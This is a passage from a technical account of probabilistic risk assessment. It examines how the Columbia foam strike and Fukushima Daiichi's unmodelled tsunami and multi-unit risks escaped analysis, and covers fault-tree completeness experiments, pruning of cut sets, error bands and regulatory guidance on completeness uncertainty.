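The way NASA organised its later PRA work made it harder to model one part of the Shuttle striking another. In 2001, less than two years before the accident, Johnson Space Center was analysing the orbiter, while Marshall was analysing the tank, boosters and main engines. Both teams worked upward from individual components and considered only Criticality 1 and 1R items. The teams had added some links for accidents that spread between parts of the Shuttle, but Paté-Cornell and Dillon found that NASA's new software still could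 not properly handle external events or common-cause failures. They argued that analysts should also work down from the loss of the vehicle, which would capture connections such as foam hitting the heat shield.

Benjamin and colleagues report that many more pieces of debris hit the orbiter after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam in the late 1990s. A risk estimate based on flights before the change would have been too low by Columbia's final flight, even if it had included the wing panels.

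Analysts before 2003 could therefore have found this scenario by asking what else the foam might hit. Predicting that it would dominate the risk was harder, because its share of the risk depended on the strength of the panels and on an increase in foam strikes that did not appear in the older data. Paté-Cornell suspected within minutes of Columbia's breakup that she knew the cause. In her comments to Stanford Magazine, she spoke of foam hitting the tiles.

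## External flooding at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) risk assessments for Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling-water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, covered failures inside the plant but left out earthquakes, fires and floods. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site and cut off almost all of its electricity, and the fuel melted in the three reactors that had been running.

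### What the assessments covered

TEPCO began making PRAs in the early 1990s. Its estimate of core damage frequency was about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) gives about one in ten million for most phases of a shutdown. The analysts considered a station blackout, in which a reactor loses both the grid and its emergency diesel generators, but they studied each reactor separately and assumed that a neighbouring reactor would still have power to share.

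That assumption adds an event to every blackout cut set, because the neighbour's supply must fail too. If an analyst gives that failure a probability of 0.01 and treats it as independent, the calculated frequency of core damage from blackouts falls a hundredfold. The assumption was reasonable for a diesel that fails to start, since TEPCO had installed the connections between reactors, but it was wrong for any cause that could disable both reactors.

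Studying one reactor at a time was normal practice internationally, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Director General's report on the accident. Some countries had gone further on external hazards. NUREG-1150, a 1990 American study, analysed them at two of its five plants and found that earthquakes and fires could contribute heavily to the risk.

A Japanese working group reviewed that study in the early 1990s. Its chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, later told the government's Investigation Committee (2012, *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*) that he had expected emergency measures based on internal-event studies to work after an earthquake too, as long as the plant did not go over a "cliff-edge".

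This argument has some merit, since the event tree for a blackout is the same whatever cut the power, but the probabilities on its branches depend on the cause. TEPCO had judged that Daiichi could withstand a blackout for eight hours, which is often long enough to repair a diesel or restore the grid. The 2011 blackout lasted nine days at Units 1 and 2 and more than fourteen at Units 3 and 4. Floods also have a clear cliff-edge effect, because electrical equipment works normally until the water reaches it and then stops.

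### The estimated height of a tsunami

TEPCO designed the plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the level that the tsunami from the 1960 Chilean earthquake reached at a nearby port. The site had no records of tsunamis from closer earthquakes, and the designers took this as support for the low figure.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO used it to raise its estimate to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. The method started from historical earthquakes and assumed that no earthquake in the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone offshore, would generate a tsunami directly off Fukushima. The tsunami calculation therefore excluded the most dangerous source, in addition to the PRA's omission of tsunamis.

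Later the same year, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government research body, warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. TEPCO did not calculate the effect of such an earthquake on Daiichi until 2008. According to Japan Press (2011), TEPCO found that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake would send waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres against its two Fukushima plants. Measured from the same level, the ground around Daiichi's Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres high.

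| Year | Estimated height | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | 3.1 m | the 1960 Chilean tsunami | built the plant to this height |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | the civil engineers' method | raised pumps, wrote procedures, sealed some buildings |
| 2008 | 8.4–15.7 m | a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima | asked for further study |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | the 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | raised the motors of seawater pumps |

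TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, published nine months after the accident, describes the 2008 work as trial calculations based on hypothetical assumptions and points out that nobody had agreed on a model of how the seabed off Fukushima would move. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to develop one in June 2009, and they were still working on it in March 2011. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures and that the regulator did not ask for any. The head of the regulator's earthquake-safety section said he first saw the figures on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

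The timeline in Nuclear Engineering International lists making buildings watertight among the measures taken after 2002, but the IAEA found no protection that would have kept water away from the emergency diesel generators.

### One in ten thousand and one in a million

TEPCO staff had also tried out a new method for estimating the probability of large tsunamis, using the Fukushima coast as their example in a 2006 conference paper, *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. They acknowledged that a tsunami could exceed the design height. They could not give a core damage frequency because engineers were still developing ways to estimate which equipment would fail and what would happen to the reactor.

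According to a footnote in the Investigation Committee's chapter, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year and concluded that the risk was not high in terms of core damage frequency.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with TEPCO's own PRA. The tsunami was about a hundred times more frequent than core damage from all internal causes combined. Tsunamis would add less to the core damage frequency than internal events only if fewer than about one in a hundred of these waves led to core damage.

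TEPCO may have expected most of them to be only a little above the design height, in which case they would have reached the seawater pumps on the shore but not the reactor buildings. Losing those pumps is serious, however, because a reactor needs them to get rid of its heat. Souma, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant*, give a 23% chance of core damage if a reactor there loses all of its seawater cooling. With that percentage, TEPCO's tsunami frequency gives

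$$0.0001 \times 0.23 = 0.000023$$

per reactor-year, about 23 times the published core damage frequency. This is a rough comparison, since the percentage comes from a newer type of reactor and some of Daiichi's diesels could run without seawater. It does show that a flood of this frequency belonged in the PRA.

Analysts could have included tsunamis despite the disagreement among seismologists by using a logic tree, which gives each theory a weight and averages the frequencies that the theories imply. The civil engineers were already doing this for the dispute about the trench. Suppose one theory implies a disastrous wave every thousand years and another implies that it never happens. With equal weights, the average is 1 in 2,000 per year. Even if the first theory gets a weight of only 1%, the average is 1 in 100,000 per year, still ten times TEPCO's figure for core damage. Excluding tsunamis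 from the scope had the same effect on the total as giving that theory a weight of zero.

### How one flood disabled the power supplies

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, while Units 4, 5 and 6 were already out of service for inspection. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesels started as designed. The first large wave arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake.

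The water was 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around Units 1 to 4. It stopped the seawater pumps and flooded diesel generators, batteries and the switchgear that distributes electricity around the plant. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their batteries as well as their main power, which left the operators without instruments. Power trucks were of little use because there was almost no dry switchgear to connect them to.

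Units 1 to 4 had eight emergency diesels. On paper, losing all of their main power required nine failures, those of the grid and of each diesel supply. If each supply failed independently one time in a hundred, the chance that all eight would fail is 0.01 to the eighth power, or one in ten million billion. Write *R* for a random failure of one supply and *F* for a flood that disables them all. The fault-tree algebra then gives

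$$(R_1 + F)\cdot(R_2 + F)\cdots(R_8 + F) = F + R_1\cdot R_2\cdots R_8$$

When the fault tree includes the flood, *F*, that one event replaces all eight diesel failures. Grid power must still be lost, but the earthquake that caused the tsunami had already cut it off. The nine-event cut set therefore became, in effect, a single event. A beta factor based on past diesel failures would not have captured this, because the flood also disabled batteries, pumps and switchgear.

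The order of the cut set does not depend on how often tsunamis occur. An analyst who added a flood to the fault tree would have found a single point of failure for four reactors before assigning the flood a probability. That finding alone would have justified estimating the cost of sealing the equipment rooms or putting a generator on higher ground.

### The reactors and plants that kept some power

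What happened at each reactor depended on small differences in what survived.

| Unit | Power after the flood | Cooling | Start of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | lost when the tsunami arrived | 4–5 hours after the tsunami |
| 2 | none | a steam-driven pump ran for about 68 hours | about 76 hours |
| 3 | batteries for about two days | two steam-driven pumps, for 20 and 14 hours | about 43 hours |
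| 4 | none | no fuel in the reactor | none |
| 5 | shared Unit 6's diesel | restored | none |
| 6 | one diesel | restored | none |

Unit 1 had a passive cooling system called an isolation condenser, which turns the reactor's steam back into water. Operators had been switching it on and off to avoid cooling the reactor too fast, and it happened to be off when the power failed. They could not see the positions of its valves and had no training in operating it under these conditions. Unit 2's pump needed battery power for remote control and was designed to run for at least four hours, but it ran for almost three days without batteries or anyone controlling it, which a PRA would have had little basis for crediting.

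Staff connected fire engines to pump water into the reactors, but the pumps could do this only when reactor pressure was low. At Browns Ferry in 1975, operators saved a reactor by opening its relief valves to lower the pressure. At Daiichi, the flood had disabled this means of recovery along with the normal cooling. The valves needed control power and compressed air. Operators couldn't open them at Unit 1, and they lowered the pressure too late at Units 2 and 3.

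The ground at Units 5 and 6 was 3 metres higher than at Units 1, 2 and 3. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived, and staff used it to power both units, whose reactors were producing much less heat after a long shutdown. TEPCO's assumption that a neighbouring unit could supply power therefore held at Unit 5 but failed at Units 1, 2 and 3, where the fuel melted.

TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, is about 12 kilometres to the south. The wave there was about 9 metres high and flooded a smaller part of the site. The plant kept one connection to the grid, and its staff cooled all four reactors without core damage. The Onagawa plant, which was nearer to the earthquake, stood on ground almost 14 metres high and also kept a grid connection. The company that built Onagawa chose a better height, but whether a power line survives is partly luck, and a PRA would have to treat it as partly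 a matter of chance.

### Earlier floods at nuclear plants

In December 1999 a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes at Le Blayais, a nuclear plant in south-western France. The water flooded parts of two reactors and disabled pumps in several safety systems. The storm had also cut some of the plant's grid connections. No fuel melted, but the same storm weakened both the outside power supply and the emergency equipment, as the earthquake and tsunami later did at Daiichi.

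The IAEA lists Le Blayais among several warnings from the twelve years before the accident. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India. In 2007 an earthquake broke a buried fire-fighting pipe at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, and the water flooded a reactor building.

Fukushima Daiichi had an earlier warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe at Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour. The water entered the room housing the reactor's emergency power system through a door and cable openings. The leak was a precursor because it showed, without relying on any theory about earthquakes, that water could reach this equipment. Even so, TEPCO's later PRAs included neither internal flooding nor the loss of several systems to one flood.

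### Whether TEPCO could have foreseen the accident

TEPCO argued that the earthquake was far larger than anyone had predicted. It broke a section of fault about 500 kilometres long, much larger than the sources that researchers had proposed, including the one in the 2002 warning. The Investigation Committee's interviews with seismologists support TEPCO's argument, since most had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench. A common theory held that such earthquakes occur where the sinking plate is young and light, as off Chile and Alaska, and many experts assumed that earthquakes repeat past patterns.

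The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki had argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. Events supported his conclusion, but he had based it partly on the theory that these earthquakes occur where the plates stick together weakly. He withdrew that theory after 2011, when the plates turned out to have been strongly stuck.

TEPCO's own calculation for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake gave a wave about as high as the real one, so the unexpected magnitude of the 2011 earthquake does not fully explain why the plant was unprepared for the flood. The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011) concluded that TEPCO had underestimated the tsunami hazard and that the extra protection it added after 2002 was insufficient. The later IAEA report notes that magnitude 9 earthquakes struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, shortly before the government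 licensed Unit 1.

Like TEPCO, a government council on disaster planning set the 2002 warning aside, after considering it between 2003 and 2006. Several of the council's experts wanted to include areas with no recorded earthquakes, but the council left those areas out. Its secretariat explained that including an earthquake created a legal duty to plan for it, so the council needed stronger grounds than a probability without a detailed fault model. That rule is understandable for spending public money across a whole region, but it is a poor one for a nuclear plant, where the consequences of being wrong are much worse and a few watertight doors might have helped.

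The regulators had several chances to widen the scope of the PRAs. Kondo told investigators that he had planned to add external events to the second round of ten-yearly safety reviews. But in 2002 the regulator discovered that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and its staff became preoccupied with restoring confidence in inspections. When the government made the safety reviews compulsory in 2003, it left PRAs voluntary, and the regulator itself stopped evaluating their results.

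Experts published a standard for earthquake PRAs in 2007, but none existed for tsunamis. Kondo also chaired a committee on safety goals from 2001 and recalled that it never discussed tsunamis. In January 2009, outside experts told the Nuclear Safety Commission that PRAs and emergency planning should be extended to external events, including floods. The commission's chairman said the members would return to the subject, but the investigators found no sign that they had.

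Nobuaki Terasaka, the head of the regulator, said that because officials had told people near the plants that they were safe, it was "extremely difficult to explain that there was a risk" on the basis of a PRA. A PRA is less likely to include an awkward hazard if the people who commission it cannot discuss its results in public.

On this evidence, the accident was foreseeable, although the size of the earthquake was a surprise and a reasonable engineer in 2008 could have doubted that a 15-metre wave was likely. TEPCO knew that such a wave was possible and had already seen water enter an emergency power room. An assessment that combined these facts could have found the plant's weakness, but none was made. The analysts who set the scope share responsibility for that omission with the organisations that accepted a figure for internal events as evidence that the plant was safe.

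### Flood and multi-unit assessments since 2011

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan issued a standard for tsunami PRAs in December 2011 and a revised one several years later. An analyst first estimates how often tsunamis of each height will occur. The next steps are to work out where the water will go, which equipment it will disable, and how likely the reactor is to survive. The core damage frequency is then

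$$\text{CDF} = \sum_h f(h)\cdot c(h)$$

where *f(h)* is the yearly frequency of tsunamis in a band of heights and *c(h)* is the probability that such a tsunami leads to core damage.

Souma and colleagues, most of whom work for TEPCO, describe the results for Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan. Their first model, from 2013, gave no credit for the seawall, watertight doors or emergency measures. Its core damage frequency was 0.00021 per reactor-year, about 200 times what TEPCO had published for internal events at Fukushima. The sites face different tsunamis, so the figure is not a corrected estimate for Fukushima, but it suggests how much risk an internal-events study can leave out at a coastal plant.

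Crediting the new defences reduced the frequency by a factor of about two thousand, to one in ten million, but that reduction depends on the defences working. A more detailed model from 2024, which follows the water across the site and through openings in the walls, gave a higher frequency of 2.3 in ten million. Tsunamis about 17 metres high contributed the most, at 28% of the total. Above roughly that height, the reactor building is likely to flood, and the model contains no effective way to prevent core damage. This cliff edge remains despite the new defences, although waves should reach it much less often than before.

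Seawall damage is the top contributor, followed closely by people leaving watertight doors open. TEPCO is considering buzzers and sensors that would warn staff about an open door. The assessment also affects maintenance. In one job, workers had to remove a device that stops seawater flowing backwards through a drain. Without it, an earthquake and tsunami could flood the pumps of all three cooling systems, so analysts calculated how long the drain could stay open before the added risk exceeded a limit. TEPCO could not have made this calculation before 2011 because it had no tsunami PRA.

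These results are for one reactor on a site with seven, and they don't show how often several reactors will fail together. Suppose two reactors each have a core damage frequency of one in a million per year. The chance that both have accidents in the same year is one in a trillion if the accidents are independent, but one in a million if every accident comes from a flood that damages both. A double accident would also release more radioactivity than a single one and leave fewer staff and pumps for each reactor.

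A multi-unit PRA also has to include the harm that one reactor's accident does to another, which separate models of each unit cannot represent. At Daiichi, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses and fire engines and stopped the pumping of seawater into that reactor. Staff were ready to resume pumping into Unit 1, which had stopped earlier, and the explosion delayed them for hours. It also closed a valve needed to relieve pressure at Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared ventilation pipes and blew up the Unit 4 building, although that unit's reactor held no fuel.

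Progress was also uneven outside Japan. In 2014 the National Research Council found that only a few American plants had PRAs that covered external floods. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was developing a Level 3 PRA, the fullest kind, for the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

### Floods rarer than the records

Even a PRA with the right scope must estimate the frequency of waves that nobody has measured. Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, tested how much that estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. They calculated the tsunami hazard as of 10 March 2011, the day before the accident, at a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 metres deep. One version limited earthquakes to the sizes experts had expected before the accident, while the other allowed neighbouring sections of the fault to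 break together, with magnitudes up to 9.6.

| Yearly chance of a higher wave | Earthquakes limited to expected sizes | Larger earthquakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 m | 25 m |

The 2011 tsunami was 6.9 metres high at this point, before it grew in shallower water. A wave of that height is expected less than once in a million years under the first version and roughly once in a thousand years under the second.

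The older version already included the 2002 warning that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. This is the best evidence for TEPCO's side of the dispute, because it suggests that a probabilistic study could have included the warning and still badly underestimated the frequency of such a wave. TEPCO's 2008 calculation produced a wave of about the right height at the plant but did not give a frequency. Sugino and colleagues built their newer version using the lessons of 2011, so it does not show what analysts would have calculated before the accident.

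This kind of error is easy to make with short records. Seismologists had relied on about four centuries of history, but the Japanese government later estimated that earthquakes like the one in 2011 recur about every 600 years on average. If such earthquakes occur at random, there is about a 50% chance that four centuries will contain none. The chance of one during a plant's forty-year life is still about 6%, which is too high to ignore.

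A longer record would improve estimates of how often large waves occur, but it would not determine what they do at the plant. Two tsunamis of equal height offshore can send very different amounts of water over a seawall, depending on how long each wave lasts and where it comes from. Analysts can simulate many combinations of these conditions, but each simulation takes time to run and to check for the door or cable opening that lets water in.

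## Why missing scenarios do not show in the results

TEPCO estimated the frequency of core-damage accidents at Fukushima Daiichi at one in a million reactor-years. Nothing in the calculation depended on the sea, so the estimate would have been the same if the plant had stood on a hilltop. A scenario missing from a PRA's list adds zero to the total, just as a harmless one would, so readers cannot tell from the total that a scenario is missing.

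### A tenfold improvement that cuts the risk by 9%

Suppose the owner of the two-pump system replaces both pumps with ones that are ten times as reliable, so that each fails once in a thousand demands. The analyst's tree still leaves out the operator who switches the cooling off.

| | Old pumps | New pumps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 99% |
| Control power fails | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | none |
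| **Modelled total** | 0.00011 | 0.000011 | 90% |
| Operator switches cooling off (not in the model) | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| **True total** | 0.00111 | 0.00101 | 9% |

The owner would correctly calculate a tenfold improvement. But replacing the pumps would also raise the ratio of true risk to modelled risk from 10 to 92. Fixing the listed problems makes the estimate less accurate, so a well-maintained plant may have a very low estimate mostly because engineers have dealt with everything they thought of.

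The new ranking is misleading too. Control power now accounts for 91% of the modelled risk, so the owner would probably buy a second power supply next, which could cut the true risk by at most 1%. The owner is unlikely to discover the mistake from the plant's own record, because with one disturbance every ten years, the operator causes a loss of cooling about once in 10,000 years.

### What error bands cover

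Analysts usually publish a range with their estimate. To calculate it, they give each basic event a range of possible probabilities, then repeatedly draw values from those ranges and recalculate the total. If the failure probability of the old pumps is uncertain by a factor of three either way, and both pumps share the same error, the modelled total ranges from about 0.00002 to 0.0009. The true total, 0.0011, is still outside that range. Testing the pumps more thoroughly would narrow the range around 0.00011 and make the analyst more confident in an estimate that is too low.

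Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that such bands give decision-makers a false impression that the analysis has dealt with uncertainty. They describe ordinary PRA as the special case in which the analyst knows every cause of failure. Their remedy is to add an event called "unknown failure causes" to the tree, under an OR gate. If *P<sub>T</sub>* is the probability of failure from any cause and *P<sub>K</sub>* the probability from the known causes, the new event has probability

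$$P_U = \frac{P_T - P_K}{1 - P_K}$$

The total, *P<sub>T</sub>*, must come from outside the tree. If similar cooling systems elsewhere have failed about once in a thousand demands, the unknown causes at the two-pump plant get a probability of 0.00089, eight times that of all the known causes combined. Everett and Dezfuli give the example of rockets, whose failure rates have never fallen much below 1 in 200 launches. An engineer can therefore doubt a claimed failure rate below 1 in 500 for a new rocket without finding a fault in the analysis. Benjamin and colleagues similarly use accident records to set numerical safety margins.

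This is a firmer basis than Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios, which relied on the absence of accidents so far, but it works only where similar systems have a record. Like that category, it gives the owner a more realistic total without identifying the operator as the problem.

### Scenarios that analysts discard

Some scenarios are missing from the results because analysts removed them. Suppose the software for the two-pump plant drops every combination with a probability below one in a million, which is about 1% of the modelled total. One combination consists of three operator errors, each with a probability of 1 in 200. If the model treats the errors as independent, their joint probability is about one in 8 million, so the software drops the combination. But if a single mistaken belief leads to all three errors, the true probability is 1 in 200, which is 45 times the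 modelled total.

If analysts apply the cut-off first and look for dependence only among the cut sets that remain, they will never examine this one. The usual check, lowering the cut-off to see whether the total changes, would not help either. Restoring the combination at its independent value raises the total by 0.1%, which seems to confirm that it was safe to leave out.

Small combinations can also add up to a significant total, since ten thousand discarded cut sets, each with a probability of one in ten million, could together contribute 0.001. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, points out that whoever prunes a fault tree has to judge the total probability of everything removed, and that experts may do this by extrapolating from roughly similar cases. He doubts that people are good at such intuitive statistics.

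*Can We Trust PSA?* compares the minimal-cut-set technique with another way of calculating and reports that the technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. A better calculation would correct the probabilities of events in the model, but it could not add an event that the analyst never entered.

Screening can remove a hazard even earlier, before analysts draw the trees that would show what it could disable. If they screen out fires as too rare, they may never discover that the cables of redundant systems run close together, as they did at Browns Ferry.

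### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice large gaps in a finished fault tree, using the familiar problem of a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and main results.

Each participant imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch of a fault tree. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a pruned tree with only three of the named branches. All participants read in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

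A group of 93 college students saw the full tree and assigned 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems". Anyone who noticed that a pruned tree was missing branches should have added those branches' share of the delays to that category. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and showed 13 of them the full tree.

| Group and missing branches | People | "Other" in full tree | "Other" expected in pruned tree | "Other" in pruned tree | Part of the missing share moved to "other" |
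|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Students assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could see. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of the delays, while those who saw the first pruned tree blamed it for 43%.

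Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other" and students with the same tree moved 16%. The groups were small, though, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

A second study produced the same result. More worryingly, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Splitting one branch into two made the problem it described seem more important, while adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

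Later work found that doctors also give less weight to possibilities that are not listed. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received an average of 50%. The others saw three more diagnoses as well, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Leaving out diagnoses can also change decisions. When 148 medical students considered a patient with fever and headache, 32% of those who read a list of five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only "sinusitis".

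### Rival explanations for the effect

The original explanation was availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come easily to mind. A missing branch doesn't come to mind, so people underrate it. *Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account, in which people judge descriptions of events and find a description more probable when it spells out the possibilities.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested two other possible explanations, that participants trusted the researchers to show them a reasonably complete tree and that they were unsure which category a fault belonged to. Trust explained none of the effect. Availability was the broad problem, and ambiguous categories added to it.

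*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. The equal share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, so pruning alone would multiply the starting point for "other" by 1.75. "Other" rose by a factor of 1.8 in the first student group, close to that prediction, but by 2.9 in the second, which equal shares alone cannot explain. Five studies in the paper support the mechanism. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a recent experiment with 603 Americans, mostly replicated earlier evidence for this kind of bias.

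A longer list of causes should help if people merely forget what they cannot see, but it may also inflate trivial items if people tend to give each listed item an equal share. Asking people to think of more omissions can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce many additional reasons for a fault gave "other" a smaller share than people who produced few, apparently because the effort made further reasons seem rare. Judging by ease in this way was a problem mainly for people who knew little about the subject.

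None of these participants built the tree, and the students had minutes to notice gaps that a PRA team has months to look for, so the experiments apply most directly to managers and reviewers who receive a finished tree.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An analysis gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of an accident into two parts, one for a sound argument and one for a flawed argument. If *p* is the probability of an accident when the argument is sound, *q* the chance that the argument is flawed and *r* the probability of an accident in that case, the total is

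$$p\,(1 - q) + r\,q$$

Suppose a PRA puts the yearly risk at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1 in 100. The formula gives

$$0.000001 \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

or 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the chance that the model is wrong. Engineers who cut the modelled risk to one in a billion would still leave a total of about 10 in a million.

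The flaw may be in the underlying theory, in the model built from it or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues illustrate a modelling failure with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Calculation errors are common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and copying. Serious flaws are harder to count, but one estimate for biomedical journals suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would face retraction if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones.

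An obvious objection is that the last two numbers in the formula are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. With the modelled risk fixed at one in a million, the total can be almost anything:

| Chance that the model is unsound | Risk if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
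| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these two numbers accurately, but argue that crude values are enough to show when an estimate is too low to take literally. Leaving out the second term, which is the product of the two numbers, is also a guess, namely that it is close to zero. Anyone who relies on the figure of one in a million has to believe that this product is well below one in a million, and should be able to say why.

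Operating experience sometimes puts an upper limit on the risk. If similar reactors have run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, a risk much above 3 in 1,000 per year is hard to believe, however bad the model is. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the second term is then at most about 3 in a million per year. The formula is therefore most troubling for systems with no operating record.

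Uncertainty about the argument is more likely to raise a very small estimate than to lower it, because there is far more room for error above the figure than below it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses an extreme case, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, but the chance of a mistake in the physics is surely much larger.

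A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe an earlier American collider that ran for five years before two researchers found a gap in the reasoning behind its safety report. After repairing it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

### How nuclear guidance treats completeness

NUREG-1855 (2017), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to uncertainty in PRAs, distinguishes three kinds. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as a leak through a pump's seal. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the PRA leaves out, and the guide covers only the hazards and operating conditions that the analysts know they have excluded.

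For these, the guide recommends a conservative or bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed model with a deliberately pessimistic one. Suppose the two-pump plant's PRA excludes floods. The analyst assumes that any flood on the site disables both pumps. If floods come once in 10,000 years, they cause at most 0.0001 cooling failures a year, about nine times the modelled frequency of 0.000011, and the plant needs a detailed flood model. If they come once in ten million years, the analyst can reasonably leave them out. The method takes little work and catches large omissions, but only for hazards that someone has already identified.

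The Commission's draft of the guide also mentions phenomena that nobody has recognized and known factors for which there is no agreed method. A bounding analysis cannot account for the unrecognized phenomena. The first edition, *NUREG 1855* (2009), recommends monitoring, feedback and corrective action so that plant staff can learn from surprises after making a decision. These steps would have been useful after the precursor at Davis-Besse if somebody had understood it.

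The guide's numerical screening limits also come partly from experience with operating reactors, and the Commission warns that they may not suit new designs. An analyst who applies them to a new design assumes that its negligible risks resemble those of operating reactors.

### What reviews, searches and margins can catch

American standards require a peer review of each PRA. Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at spotting errors that leave visible cues, such as a gate of the wrong type, but considers omissions much harder to spot. An expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably comparing it with earlier trees for similar systems, and so notices typical omissions but may miss new ones.

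The National Research Council reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has built its own risk model of every American plant and checks it against the owner's. In 2014, however, the Commission reviewed an owner's PRA in detail only when the owner used it to support a change to the plant's licensing basis, so some PRAs might never get a detailed review.

Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. If two fully independent analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two teams with the same training and list of hazards can miss the same scenarios, just as identical pumps can share a defect. If a tenth of serious flaws are shared (a beta factor of 0.1), the chance that both analyses are flawed is about 1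 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

Systematic hazard searches make analysts less reliant on memory. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant pipe by pipe and asks what could cause no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. At the two-pump plant, asking how the flow could stop while both pumps were healthy would quickly lead the team to the off switch. The method works well for failures in what a system is designed to do, but Everett and Dezfuli find that missing scenarios typically involve organizational problems or interactions that nobody designed, like foam from the Shuttle's tank hitting its wing. Testing the whole system can reveal such interactions, but Benjamin and colleagues note that these tests usually cost too much to repeat often enough to find rare ones.

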